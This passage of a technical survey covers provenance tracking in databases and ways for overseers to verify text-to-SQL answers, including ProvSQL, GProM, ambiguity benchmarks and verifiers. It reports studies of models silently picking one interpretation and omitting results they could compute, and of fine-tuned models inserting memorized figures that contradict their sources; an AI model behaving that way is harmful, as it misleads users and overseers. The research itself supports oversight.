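This reasoning relies on the closed-world assumption, under which anything the database doesn't contain is false. But an inspector may have visited Cedar in 2025 and lost the form. The evidence supports only "the database has no inspection of Cedar in 2025". If a model shortens this to "nobody inspected Cedar in 2025", its answer goes beyond the evidence.

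Lee and colleagues distinguish this approach, which looks for the rows that would have to exist, from another that looks for the step in the query that removed the candidates. The second approach is better at catching a faulty query. For example, if a model misspells "North", the second approach can report that every row failed the condition on the region.

Listing failed derivations soon becomes impractical. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2020) describes an analyst at Airbnb who wants to know why Seattle's Queen Anne district had no shared rooms available on one date. A toy version of the data, with six listings and four availability records, has 2,160 failed derivations. Only 8 of them involve the district's two actual shared rooms, each at four possible prices. The rest combine values that match neither room. The full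 dataset has about 15 trillion failed derivations.

A single failed derivation, such as listing 8403 not being available for $130, would be short but nearly useless. The paper's method instead finds patterns, such as "shared rooms in apartments in Queen Anne were unavailable at any price". It scores a set of patterns by the share of failed derivations they cover and by how much detail they add to the question. These goals conflict, because a pattern with no detail covers everything. To avoid generating trillions of derivations, the software samples them at random and discards any that lead to rows the query did return. The coverage figures are therefore estimates, and the sample may miss a rare reason.

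### Aggregates of aggregates

Some questions use one aggregate to compute another result. Answering "Which regions had more than five violations in 2026?" means totaling the violations for each region and then comparing each total with five, written in SQL as HAVING SUM(violations) > 5. With symbols in place of rows, the total for the North isn't yet a number, so the comparison is neither true nor false. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the whole comparison as a new symbol and resolve it once someone substitutes numbers. This works for counts, but in many other semirings the comparison never resolves. In their 2025 paper on ProvSQL, Sen and colleagues left out nested aggregates because they saw "no clear semantics" for them across arbitrary semirings.

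The 2026 paper by Sen and colleagues settles part of this. It considers every non-empty selection of a group's rows, which it calls a possible world, and keeps the worlds in which the comparison holds. The North has two contributions, so there are three worlds:

| Contributions present | Total | More than 5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i2·s1 only | 1 | No |
| i4·s2 only | 6 | Yes |
| Both | 7 | Yes |

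The last two rows combine into the true-or-false formula i4·s2. The North stays on the list as long as i4 and s2 are correct, whether or not i2 is. This formula is more useful to an overseer than the lineage, which would list all four rows as if they mattered equally.

The number of worlds doubles with every row. The researchers found shortcuts for common cases, such as minimums, maximums and counts with a small fixed threshold, but proved that some queries of this kind are NP-complete. Their definition agrees with the provenance of an equivalent query without aggregates for true-or-false formulas, but not for many other semirings, where they adopt it because software can compute it.

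Their method still rejects any query that aggregates over aggregates, such as the average of the sites' totals. Over both years, Alder has 5 violations, Birch 6 and Cedar 2, so the average is 13/3, or about 4.3. Without i4, Birch's total falls to 0 and the average to 7/3, or about 2.3. If we also remove i3, an inspection that found nothing, Birch has no rows left and drops out, and the average rises to 7/2 = 3.5. A general definition would have to track both the totals and which groups still exist, under every kind of annotation. For now, a system can link the 4.3 to the three totals and each total to its inspections, and leave the overseer to recalculate the average.

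### What to show instead of a million rows

The shortest substitute for a full list of rows is the query with a count of the rows it used. A manager who knows that the North has two sites, each inspected once a year, can see that "7 violations, from 2 inspections" fits a single year and "11 violations, from 4 inspections" does not, so the count can reveal that the query is missing a condition on the year. The count doesn't show whether the values in those rows are correct.

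Grouped contributions show more. Splitting the mistaken 11 by year gives 4 for 2025 and 7 for 2026, and the error would be plain even if each number summarized a million rows. The overseer can also check that the parts add up to the total. But a split reveals only errors related to the chosen column. Splitting the same 11 by site gives 5 for Alder and 6 for Birch, which looks reasonable. To check an average, the overseer also needs the number of rows in each group, because the average of the group averages generally differs from the overall average.

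Samples bring back individual rows. Afrati, Fotakis and Vasilakopoulos (2013), in *Efficient Lineage for SUM Aggregate Queries*, draw rows at random, with each row's chance proportional to its share of the total. A large value can come up several times, and every draw stands for an equal slice of the total. Their worked example makes 8,852 draws from a table of about 1.01 million salaries:

| Salary | Rows in the table | Different rows in the sample | True subtotal | Estimated subtotal |
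| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 497 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 681 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 6,809 | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

An overseer won't read 8,000 rows but can query the sample instead of the full table, for example to see whether one department accounts for most of an implausible total. Afrati and colleagues prove that the sample gives good estimates of subtotals that make up a large part of the whole, provided the overseer chooses the questions before looking at the sample.

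The sample misses groups of rows with small subtotals, as the last row of the table shows. If those thousand salaries of 10 were typing errors for 1 million, the true total would be about a billion higher, and the sample would contain none of them. A plain random sample of 100 rows would have only about a 9% chance of including any. A query that counts salaries below 1,000 would find them all, but only if the overseer thought to run it.

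## The cost of recording provenance in a database

An overseer can trace an answer to its source rows only if software has worked out the link between them. The software can do this while the query runs (eager capture) or wait until someone asks about the answer (lazy capture). As *Smoke* (Psallidas and Wu, 2018) describes, eager capture slows down every query but makes later lookups fast, while lazy capture leaves the original query alone but requires more work for each lookup.

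### Recording links while the query runs

Smoke is a research database engine that captures lineage eagerly. Suppose the manager asks for the total number of violations at each site over both years. A database can answer this by building a table in memory with one entry per site and adding each inspection to its site's running total. Smoke builds the same table but also notes the position of every row that it adds:

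| Site | Running total | Positions in Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 5 | 1, 2 |
| Birch | 6 | 3, 4 |
| Cedar | 2 | 5 |

To trace Alder's 5, Smoke goes straight to positions 1 and 2 and finds i1 and i2.

Reusing a table that the engine needs anyway keeps the overhead low. Psallidas and Wu tested Smoke on four queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark with artificial data on customers, orders and suppliers. With 1 GB of data, capturing provenance added at most 22% to the running time. It added 70% on average to a bare grouping query like the one above, mostly because the lists of positions kept outgrowing the space set aside for them. Sending each link to a separate storage system made the grouping query up to 250 times slower.

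In a table of 10 million rows divided into 5,000 groups, Smoke usually found a group's source rows in about a millisecond. That was up to 100,000 times faster than lazy capture, which had to scan the whole table. But when a group contained a large share of the table, the scan could be faster, because reading rows in order is more efficient than jumping between them. Smoke's advantage is therefore greatest for answers with few source rows, which are also the ones an overseer can realistically read.

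Smoke's main drawback is that it is a separate database engine. It keeps all the data in memory and runs each query on a single processor thread. An inspectorate that already uses PostgreSQL would have to replace its database to get these results.

### Recovering links afterwards

GProM takes the lazy approach and runs between the user and an existing database, such as PostgreSQL or Oracle. The user writes PROVENANCE OF in front of a query, and GProM rewrites the query into ordinary SQL that returns the source rows next to each result. In the result of the query for regions with violations in 2026, North would appear twice, once next to i2 and s1 and once next to i4 and s2. Each row represents one product in the polynomial i2·s1 + i4·s2.

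This format becomes bulky for aggregates. Psallidas and Wu point out that it repeats a total for every source row, so a total over a million inspections would appear a million times.

Queries run at their normal speed unless someone asks for their provenance. Tracing it later can be slow, because the rewritten queries have an unusual structure and databases often choose slow ways to run them, as Arab, Feng and colleagues report in *GProM*. The GProM system therefore has its own optimizer. To trace a total, for example, it can either join the total back to its source rows or compute the total alongside each row. It uses the database's estimates of how much work each version would take and picks the one that takes less. In experiments reported in *Heuristic and Cost-based Optimization for Diverse Provenance Tasks* (2018), GProM's optimizations made tracing several orders of magnitude faster,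 so a lazy system without them may be too slow to use.

Waiting does have the advantage that the software can use the overseer's question to skip irrelevant work. PUG, the extension of GProM that explains missing rows, does this. In an example from Lee and colleagues, someone asks about the route from New York to Seattle, and PUG ignores derivations for every other pair of cities.

### How ProvSQL works

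ProvSQL brings eager capture to PostgreSQL. It adds a column to each table the user wants to track and gives every row a random identifier in place of a label such as i1 or s1. ProvSQL rewrites each query on these tables before PostgreSQL plans how to run it. GProM rewrites queries too, but only when someone requests provenance.

The rewriting follows five rules, for projections, joins, DISTINCT, differences and aggregates. These rules add the annotation arithmetic to the query, so PostgreSQL computes the annotations along with the result. Sen and colleagues prove that the rewritten query produces the annotations the theory requires.

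The new column has room for an identifier but not for a long polynomial, so ProvSQL gives each combination of rows its own identifier and records what that identifier stands for in a separate file. These records form a provenance circuit, a network of small calculations. Its inputs are the source rows, and each gate performs one operation, such as plus or times. ProvSQL computes a gate's identifier from its operation and the identifiers of its inputs, so the same combination always gets the same identifier, and other gates can refer to that identifier instead of repeating the combination.

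A circuit can be much smaller than the polynomial it represents. Suppose the manager asks which regions had inspections in both 2025 and 2026, and the query lists the regions for each year before joining the two lists. North's annotation is

(i1·s1 + i3·s2) · (i2·s1 + i4·s2).

The circuit needs seven operations for this. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products of four symbols each, so the saving is small. But if the North had 100 sites and the question covered ten years, the polynomial would have 100¹⁰ products (1 followed by 20 zeros), while the circuit would need only about two thousand operations.

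Software can evaluate the circuit without multiplying it out. To check whether North would remain in the result without i4, it sets i4 to 0 and works through the seven operations. This saves nothing if the overseer wants a list of every witness, because in the ten-year example that list would be as long as the polynomial.

The circuit still grows with use, since it has a gate for each source row and for each operation in each query. Sen and colleagues first stored it in an ordinary database table, but queries running at the same time interfered with each other. They then tried shared memory, which didn't scale and left the circuit vulnerable to crashes. ProvSQL now writes it to append-only files outside the database tables.

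The 2025 version of ProvSQL supports joins, unions, differences, DISTINCT, grouping and aggregates, but not outer joins or subqueries in the WHERE clause. Our query for sites without an inspection in 2025 uses NOT IN with such a subquery, so someone would have to rewrite it with EXCEPT, the SQL keyword for a difference. If ProvSQL can't track a query, it returns an error instead of unreliable provenance. A text-to-SQL system could pass this error to the model and ask it to rewrite the query.

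ProvSQL has since added support for recursive queries, according to its release notes (ProvSQL, 2026). These queries repeatedly apply a step to their own results, for example to follow a chain of train connections of any length.

### What the benchmark found

Only six of the 22 standard TPC-H queries ran unchanged on the 2025 version of ProvSQL. Sen and colleagues added five simplified TPC-H queries and 18 of their own, for a total of 29. They compared the running time with and without provenance on databases of 1 to 10 GB, running each experiment ten times on a consumer computer with 64 GB of memory.

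Overall, queries took about two to three times as long with provenance tracking. This ratio stayed nearly constant as the database grew, which suggests that tracking scales about as well as the queries themselves.

The overhead varied more across individual queries. Two of the standard queries had a high overhead, but less than a factor of four. For another, the overhead disappeared at 8 GB because the rewriting happened to make PostgreSQL choose a faster way to run the query. ProvSQL did worst on TPC-H query 1, which computes eight aggregates over the largest table, and ran out of memory when the database was larger than 2 GB.

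That failure matters because managers often ask for totals and averages, and none of the 18 custom queries computes an aggregate. The typical overhead is therefore more representative of questions like "which regions had violations?" than of "how many violations were there?" Smoke handled query 1 at 1 GB with little overhead, but it records only which rows went into each total, while ProvSQL builds an expression that an overseer can recalculate.

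Sen and colleagues also ran GProM on the 1 GB database. ProvSQL recorded provenance for all 29 queries, while GProM completed 18, ran out of memory on three and didn't support the other eight. GProM supports some aggregates, but not in the semiring form that the test required. Adding indexes, which help a database find rows quickly, made GProM much faster, but it was still significantly slower than ProvSQL on the queries that both could handle. On one of the two queries that the researchers also ran on larger databases, the times were comparable. ProvSQL's developers designed this benchmark, and it doesn't account for GProM's advantage of not slowing down untraced queries.

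The figures may already be out of date. In October 2026, ProvSQL (2026) announced a version that makes tracking "much cheaper".

### What the proofs cover

Much of the theory behind ProvSQL has been proved in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. ProvSQL's *Provenance in databases, in Lean 4* covers the query rewriting and a large part of SQL. In their 2026 paper on conditions such as "more than five violations", Sen and colleagues prove in Lean every result that Lean can express, leaving out only some limits on running time.

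These proofs show that the rules are right, but the program that applies them can still contain mistakes. Before the October release, the developers spent two months running ProvSQL on thousands of real-world queries and comparing its results with PostgreSQL's. When they found a wrong answer, they either corrected it or made ProvSQL refuse the query.

ProvSQL also had a bug, now fixed, that could make it stop tracking provenance for the rest of a session without any warning. Queries still returned results, but without the provenance column. Software that shows an overseer provenance links should therefore treat a missing column as a fault, not as an answer with no sources.

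### Keeping the rows as they were

These benchmarks ran queries on data that didn't change. In a real database, a clerk may correct i4 from 6 violations to 5 after the manager has received the total of 7, and the total then looks like a mistake. A stored link doesn't prevent this, because it leads to the corrected row. Lazy capture has a bigger problem, because it runs the rewritten query on the current tables and so traces the current answer instead of the one the manager received.

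To trace a past answer, GProM needs an audit log and "time travel", the ability to query a table as it stood earlier. The log records the SQL text of each statement, when it ran and which group of changes it belonged to. Arab, Gawlick and colleagues show in *A Generic Provenance Middleware for Database Queries, Updates, and Transactions* that the same two features are enough to trace changes to the data. GProM turns the clerk's correction into a query that runs on the old table and returns the new 5 next to the old 6, so the overseer can see that 7 was the right total at the time.

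Most database systems offer both features, but old versions of rows take up space, and how much depends mainly on how often the data changes. If clerks correct 10,000 rows a month in a table of a million, the database keeps 10,000 old versions for that month. Saving a full copy of the table every day would add about 30 million rows a month. A system could also copy the source rows into its log with each answer. This takes little space for the four rows behind the 7, but a lot for a national total that people request every day.

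If an agent produced the answer, the database must also store its exchanges with the model. Zheng and Yang (2027) explain in *TrajectoryDB* that each request to the model usually repeats the earlier conversation, so these records are large but repetitive. A general-purpose compression program shrank the records from their own service by a factor of 20, while PostgreSQL's built-in compression shrank them by a factor of less than two.

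An organization must also decide how long to keep this data. If the inspectorate deletes old row versions after 90 days, GProM can't reliably trace a four-month-old answer. ProvSQL's circuit would still show that North was in the result because of rows i2 and s1, or i4 and s2, but not what those rows contained at the time.

Keeping the evidence for longer creates a privacy risk. A harmless total can link to rows that name victims or witnesses, so the links need the same access controls as the tables. Old versions also preserve details that someone meant to delete. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and deleting the current row isn't enough if copies remain in the history or the log. ProvSQL's circuit can also contain personal data, because it stores the individual values behind each total, and removing them requires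 a separate clean-up of its files.

### Which costs apply to every answer

The table leaves out the reviewer's time and the extra model calls needed when a model reads the rows itself.

| Cost | Eager capture | Lazy capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower original query | Every answer | None |
| Storing the links | Every answer | None by default |
| Logging the query and its time | Every answer | Every answer |
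| Keeping old row versions | Every change to the data | Every change to the data |
| Finding the source rows | On request, usually a quick lookup | On request, a new and possibly slow query |

Whether eager or lazy capture uses less computing time depends on how often overseers trace an answer to its evidence. Suppose eager capture doubles the running time of every query, and a lazy trace takes as long as ten ordinary queries. Lazy capture then uses less time if overseers trace fewer than one answer in ten. If eager capture triples the running time, the threshold rises to one in five.

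The added wait may matter more to the user than the total computing time. If a query takes 0.3 seconds, tripling it adds 0.6 seconds, which the user probably won't notice while waiting for a model to write the query and phrase the answer. Eager capture is then an easy choice if the database can store the links. For a report query that takes ten minutes, tripling the time adds twenty minutes, so it makes more sense to keep the log and the old row versions and trace the answer only if someone questions it.

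## When the query does not match the question

Database provenance explains the query that ran, even if the model misread the question. The overseer has to compare the query with the question separately, and a list of source rows often doesn't help with that comparison.

### Two averages from the same five rows

Suppose the manager asks for the average number of violations. The model can average over all the inspections:

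```sql
SELECT AVG(violations) FROM Inspections;
```

This gives 13/5 = 2.6. Or the model can work out an average for each site and then average those:

```sql
SELECT AVG(site_mean)
FROM (SELECT AVG(violations) AS site_mean
      FROM Inspections GROUP BY site) AS site_means;
```

The site means are 2.5 for Alder, 3 for Birch and 2 for Cedar, so their average is 2.5. Both averages are reasonable ways to read the question. Both queries have the same lineage, i1 to i5, so the overseer can't tell from the row list which average the model computed.

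The query text does show the difference, and so does an expression that keeps the arithmetic. The 2.6 is (4 + 1 + 0 + 6 + 2)/5, where every inspection counts for one fifth. The 2.5 is ((4 + 1)/2 + (0 + 6)/2 + 2/1)/3, where Cedar's only inspection counts for one third and each of the others for one sixth. The results are close only by chance. If the Cedar inspector had found 8 violations instead of 2, the averages would be 3.8 and 4.5.

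*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a real case, an influential study which reported that high public debt slows economic growth. The study averaged growth within each country and then across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. When later researchers corrected the data and gave every year equal weight, the calculated growth rate for high-debt countries rose from −0.1% to 2.2% a year.

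### How often models choose silently

A model makes a silent choice when a question leaves open how to compute the answer and the model picks one way without saying so. Silent choices are hard to catch because the SQL is correct for one reading of the question, so a check for wrong SQL does not flag them.

Xu and colleagues built SpecBridge, a controlled test of such choices. Each case consists of three requests that are identical except for the choice. In one example, about the rental prices of a group of films, one request specifies the mean of the films' daily prices, another specifies the average price divided by the average duration, and the open request contains only the phrase "average rental price per day". If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first calculation gives ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00 and the second gives $6/4 = $1.50.

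This design separates three kinds of failure. If a model gets a specific request wrong, it can't compute that interpretation. If it gets both specific requests right but returns only one of the results for the open request, it has failed to report the other, which it could compute. If it points out an ambiguity that the wording has already settled, it has raised a false alarm.

The choices come from benchmark questions that models had failed. They include whether to count rows or distinct things, whether to return every tied row, and how to treat missing values. Software confirmed that each test's two interpretations give different results on the database. Two of the researchers then reviewed 307 tests without seeing any model's answers and kept 232 in which a reasonable analyst could intend either interpretation. The results cover 204 of these, limited to types of choice on which real benchmark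 answers differ.

The study tested two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Their instructions were to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle and to add SQL for other interpretations. They answered specific requests correctly 80% to 98% of the time and almost never raised a false alarm. But in the tests where a model could compute both interpretations, Sonnet returned both for the open request only 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%.

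In 72% to 94% of the tests where a model left out an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it alone, so most of these misses were failures to report a result the model could compute. The models named the choice in 38% to 70% of all tests, which at least warned the user.

Sonnet, the best of the four, returned both interpretations in 68% of the tests about the level of averaging, the choice that gives either 2.6 or 2.5. It returned both in 43% of the tests about what to count, and in one of the 22 tests about how to handle ties.

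Asking the same question several times is a poor way to find the other interpretation. On 55 of the tests, five answers containing only SQL included both interpretations in at most 14 cases for any model, while a single answer from Sonnet with an explanation included both in 34. An overseer who takes agreement between repeated answers as a sign that the query is right may just be seeing the same unstated choice five times. Explanations are more useful, because when a model stated its interpretation, it matched the SQL at least 99% of the time.

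### Giving both answers

The models can usually compute the missing interpretations, so a system can recover many of them without a stronger model. In Xu and colleagues' method, Decide-Then-Answer, one call to the model lists the possible interpretations and writes each as a full request. If there is only one, a second call answers it. Otherwise, the model answers up to four interpretations, each in a separate call, and the database runs all the queries. The manager might then read: "The average was 2.6 violations per inspection. If every site counts equally, it was 2.5."

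Commercial assistants typically return one answer and state how they interpreted the question. Decide-Then-Answer returned every interpretation of open requests more often than this approach did, by 63 percentage points, with no loss of precision on clear requests. The gain was 29 points on AMBROSIA, an existing benchmark of ambiguous questions.

The 63 points sound better than they are, because a system that returns a single query can't return two interpretations. A fairer comparison is with a single call that may return several queries:

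| Model | Method | Open requests fully answered (of 111) | AMBROSIA questions fully answered (of 90) | Precision on specific requests | Calls per SpecBridge request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet | Single call | 64 | 26 | 94.6% | 1.0 |
| Sonnet | Decide-Then-Answer | 78 | 32 | 96.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Single call | 47 | 18 | 83.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Decide-Then-Answer | 62 | 37 | 93.7% | 2.5 |

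The method still helps both models, but it leaves more than half of the AMBROSIA questions incomplete. SpecBridge also tests only one choice at a time, while a real question can leave several open.

The system could instead ask the user what they mean. In a simulated conversation, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question did. The simulated user always recognized the interpretation it had in mind, but a real manager may not.

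Once the user has picked an interpretation, many systems have a model rewrite the request. Xu and colleagues got better results by keeping the original wording and adding the chosen interpretation as a single clause. This gave the right result for 81% of interpretations, 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points more than the rewrites. The rewrites usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column.

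### How accurate the queries are

The most widely used test of text-to-SQL is BIRD, which has 12,751 questions on 95 databases. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a human-written reference query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives 81.67% as the strongest published test result, from Agentar-Scale-SQL. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* puts Google's specialized system at 80.04%, GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD's leaderboard.

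Results are much worse on the databases of large organizations. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027) had GPT-6 Luna write queries for 305 questions, mostly about an enterprise database with 175 tables. Only 62 of the queries passed the benchmarks' own scoring.

Writing SQL no longer seems to be the main difficulty. The four models in the SpecBridge study answered 49% to 74% of 100 BIRD questions correctly from the original wording, and 96% to 100% when given an exact description of the reference query in words. The models could therefore write nearly all of the queries when told exactly what each one should do. This doesn't mean that the original questions were all ambiguous, because the description includes every step of the query.

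Benchmark questions and reference queries sometimes contain errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited both with the help of an AI agent, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark. These errors include ambiguous questions. One BIRD question is about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten.

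Jin and colleagues then corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to first. The original ranking on these questions was only weakly related to the corrected one.

Unstated choices of interpretation also distort the scores. Xu and colleagues found 79 BIRD questions with two valid interpretations that give different answers. Accepting both raised the four models' combined accuracy on these questions from 25% to 57%. For "Who is the tallest superhero?", the reference query returns one hero, although two are tied. Another question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Most people would answer 55, but BIRD marks it wrong.

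Conversely, a wrong query can return the right result by chance, as the query for regions with violations did without its condition on the year. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for a database on which the generated query and the reference query give different results. The search revealed wrong queries that had passed the usual test, as well as ambiguous questions and faulty reference queries.

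A score of 80% therefore measures how often the system agrees with the people who wrote the benchmark, on the benchmark's databases, and not how likely the manager is to get the answer they meant.

### Comparing the query with the question

The fact that a query runs is very weak evidence that it is correct. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compares several signals by the probability that each ranks a correct query above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows scored 0.5.

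An overseer who doesn't read SQL can use a restatement of the query in words, clause by clause, next to the question. Take the query that was supposed to count violations in the North in 2026 but left out the year and returned 11:

| Words in the question | Part of the query | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "how many violations" | SUM(violations) | Adds up the violations |
| "in the North" | region = 'North' | Keeps only sites in the North |
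| "in 2026" | None | Nothing |

A reader can see the error in the last row without looking at the data. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) automates part of this check. It uses fixed rules to find certain words in the question and test whether the query has a matching part. For example, "unique" calls for DISTINCT and "average" for AVG. If a part is missing, the model has to repair the query.

PV-SQL also lets the model look at sample rows before it writes the query, in case the database stores "California" as "CA". Tian and Zhang classify about 41% of errors on BIRD as misunderstandings of the database. Together, the two steps raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, from 52% to 65%. But the rules are deliberately narrow. The queries behind 2.6 and 2.5 both contain AVG, so both would pass.

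Restatement works less well when a model does the comparison. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model translated each query back into a question without seeing the original question, then rated how similar the two were. It caught only 43 of 243 incorrect queries and gave 89 of the other 200 the highest possible rating. A general phrase like "average violations" can describe two different queries equally well. Ordinary software can write a more exact restatement. The text it writes for SpecBridge spells out every join, filter and rule for ties, so a long query produces a long restatement.

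### Stepping through a query

*I-Rex* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows the intermediate tables a query produces. When the user selects a row of the result, the tool highlights the rows it came from at each stage. An overseer checking the 2.5 would see the three site means and could ask why they are there.

In Hu and colleagues' example, a query estimates the weekly revenue of several bars, assuming that customers buy every beer they like and any beer that costs $2 or less. One bar's revenue looks too high. Tracing the figure back shows that it includes $4 from a customer, Ben, for a beer he doesn't like. The query checks only whether Ben likes any beer, not whether he likes this one. Lineage helps to find the faulty query here, but only because the user already found the figure suspicious.

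Hu and colleagues tested I-Rex in a database course and analyzed the answers of 140 students. Those who used it found bugs faster, taking 13 minutes instead of 21 on one problem and 19 instead of 28 on another, but they didn't find more bugs. Students could use the tool only on their second problem and were free to ignore it, so practice and self-selection may explain part of the difference. Unlike an overseer, they also knew that each query was wrong and had the correct output in front of them.

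### Splitting a query into parts

Long queries are hard to judge as a whole. Zhang and colleagues' system, DecoVal, splits a query into smaller ones, called blocks, and gives each block its own question. The blocks combine into a query equivalent to the original, so it keeps any mistakes the original had.

One example is a question about revenue from small orders, where "small" means less than 20% of the average quantity for the same part. If the model leaves out "for the same part", the full query still looks plausible. After the query is split into blocks, one block is supposed to return the threshold for a given part, but its SQL doesn't take a part as input, so the mistake is much easier to see.

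Twenty students who knew SQL each checked one whole query and one that DecoVal had split into blocks. They caught the error in 4 of 11 incorrect whole queries and 10 of 11 incorrect split ones. In 9 of those 10, they rejected the faulty block or one that used its result. They accepted all the correct queries either way. The difference is large, though it comes from a small number of cases. Checking an incorrect query took a median of about 16 minutes with DecoVal and 8 without. Some of the extra time is avoidable, because the students had to finish every block even after finding an error.

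Models benefited less. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61 of 243 incorrect queries when it judged them whole and 97 when it judged the blocks. It also wrongly rejected 8 of 62 correct queries when it judged the blocks, up from 6, and the cost per query rose from 2 cents to 8. With smaller blocks, the models caught more errors but rejected more correct queries.

Splitting a query can also hide errors in how its parts fit together. In one query, a join kept rows that had no match, and a later grouping turned them into extra rows in the result. Each block looked right by itself, and the model detected the problem only in the whole query. Splitting can also fail to reveal unstated choices about what to calculate. DecoVal could separate the site means from the final average in the query behind 2.5, which would make the choice visible. But the query behind 2.6 is already a single simple step, and nothing in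 it suggests that the manager might have wanted an average by site.

### Automatic verifiers

A verifier is a model that estimates whether a query is correct, so that the system can hold back doubtful answers or send them to a person. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier on 67 named signals, such as whether the question is ambiguous, whether the join columns make sense and whether the query uses DISTINCT. An overseer can look up which signals lowered a query's score and the evidence behind them, but many of the signals are judgments by a language model.

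On 1,521 queries for databases it had not seen in training, TraceSQL scored 0.645 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. That was better than the 0.583 of GradeSQL-7B, an earlier verifier that gives only a score, but it is still too low to rely on. TraceSQL also accepted only 60% of BIRD's own reference queries, though some of those rejections may be correct because many of the references contain errors.

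General-purpose models did better in Richardson's comparison. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 0.77 when they judged queries written by GPT-4o-mini. They made different mistakes, and combining them raised the score to 0.82. Verifiers that Richardson trained for the task scored nearly 0.8 on familiar databases but only about 0.66 on new ones. An organization with one stable database could therefore train a useful verifier if it has enough checked examples.

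With a target error rate of 30%, even the combined judges let through answers to only 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were still wrong by BIRD's standard. Asking the model to review its own work was worse. GPT-4o-mini reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all of its revised queries, and fewer than half were correct. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better judges.

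A stronger verifier won't necessarily solve the problem of silent choices. TraceSQL's training data labels a query as correct if it matches BIRD's reference. If the reference returns only one of two superheroes tied for tallest, the training data labels a query that returns both as an error, and a verifier that learns these labels well will reject the more complete answer.

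## Tying each number in the answer to a recorded value

Even when the query is right and the database returns the correct 7, the model may write a different number in its answer. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case in which models with extra training on financial text inserted figures they had memorized, whatever the source contained. Where a source reported growth of 142%, they wrote 11% to 14%, and one model put "USD 3.3 billion" into 37% of its outputs. The original model, without the extra training, produced none of these memorized figures.

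An overseer could compare every number in an answer with the query result by hand. Software can do this instead if each number is tied to a recorded value.

### Building the sentence from provenance

The strictest approach doesn't let a language model write the sentence at all. In *Provenance for Natural Language Queries* (2017), Deutch, Frost and Gilad describe NLProv, a system that assembles the answer from the user's own question:

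1. An older program, NaLIR, analyzes the grammar of the question and translates it into a query. NLProv records which words became which parts of the query.
2. A database engine runs the query and records which stored values filled each part.
3. NLProv puts those values back into the question in place of the matching words.

The main example is the query "return the organization of authors who published papers in database conferences after 2005". One answer names TAU (Tel Aviv University) as the organization of Tova M., then gives a paper's title, the conference and the year. It replaces "authors" with "Tova M." and "after 2005" with "in 2014".

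If a result has many derivations, a sentence for each would be tedious to read, so NLProv factors out common terms, as in algebra. Suppose the manager asks for the regions of sites that had violations in 2026. With values in place of row labels, the provenance of North is North·Alder·2026 + North·Birch·2026. NLProv can shorten this to North·(Alder·2026 + Birch·2026), which reads as "North is the region of Alder and Birch" with a year after each site. It does not use the even shorter North·2026·(Alder + Birch), because the year belongs to the phrase about the sites in the question, and an expression that puts the year first is hard to turn back into a sentence with the question's structure.

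Longer lists become counts, such as 43 authors from TAU with 170 papers at 31 conferences. Fifteen non-expert users rated these summaries 4.82 out of 5 for clarity, against 4.58 for the full factored sentences. They also rated the summaries slightly more detailed, although the summaries contain less information. Writing the sentences added 16% to query running time.

Deutch, Frost and Gilad argue in *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020) that the extra detail also helps users notice when the system has mistranslated a question, for example by applying "after 2005" to the year a conference began. The user study didn't test this, because participants rated the answers but did not look for errors. The 2017 system also doesn't support aggregates, so it couldn't report the manager's total of 7.

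### SymGen: the model writes names, software inserts values

SymGen, from Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, lets a language model write the words but not the values. The model receives the data with a name for each value. For the inspectorate in 2026, that might be:

```
north.violations: 7
north.inspections: 2
south.violations: 2
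south.inspections: 1
```

The instructions tell the model to write the name wherever it would write the value:

```
Inspectors found {{ north.violations }} violations in the North in 2026.
```

A parser, a simple program with fixed rules, then replaces the name with 7. The finished sentence looks ordinary, but a reader who hovers over the 7 sees which value it came from. Text the model wrote itself is not highlighted, and MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* explains that this shows readers where to look more closely.

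The model can write the names directly, or write a normal answer first and then convert it. The second method generates about twice as much text and worked reliably only with GPT-4, the stronger of the two models tested.

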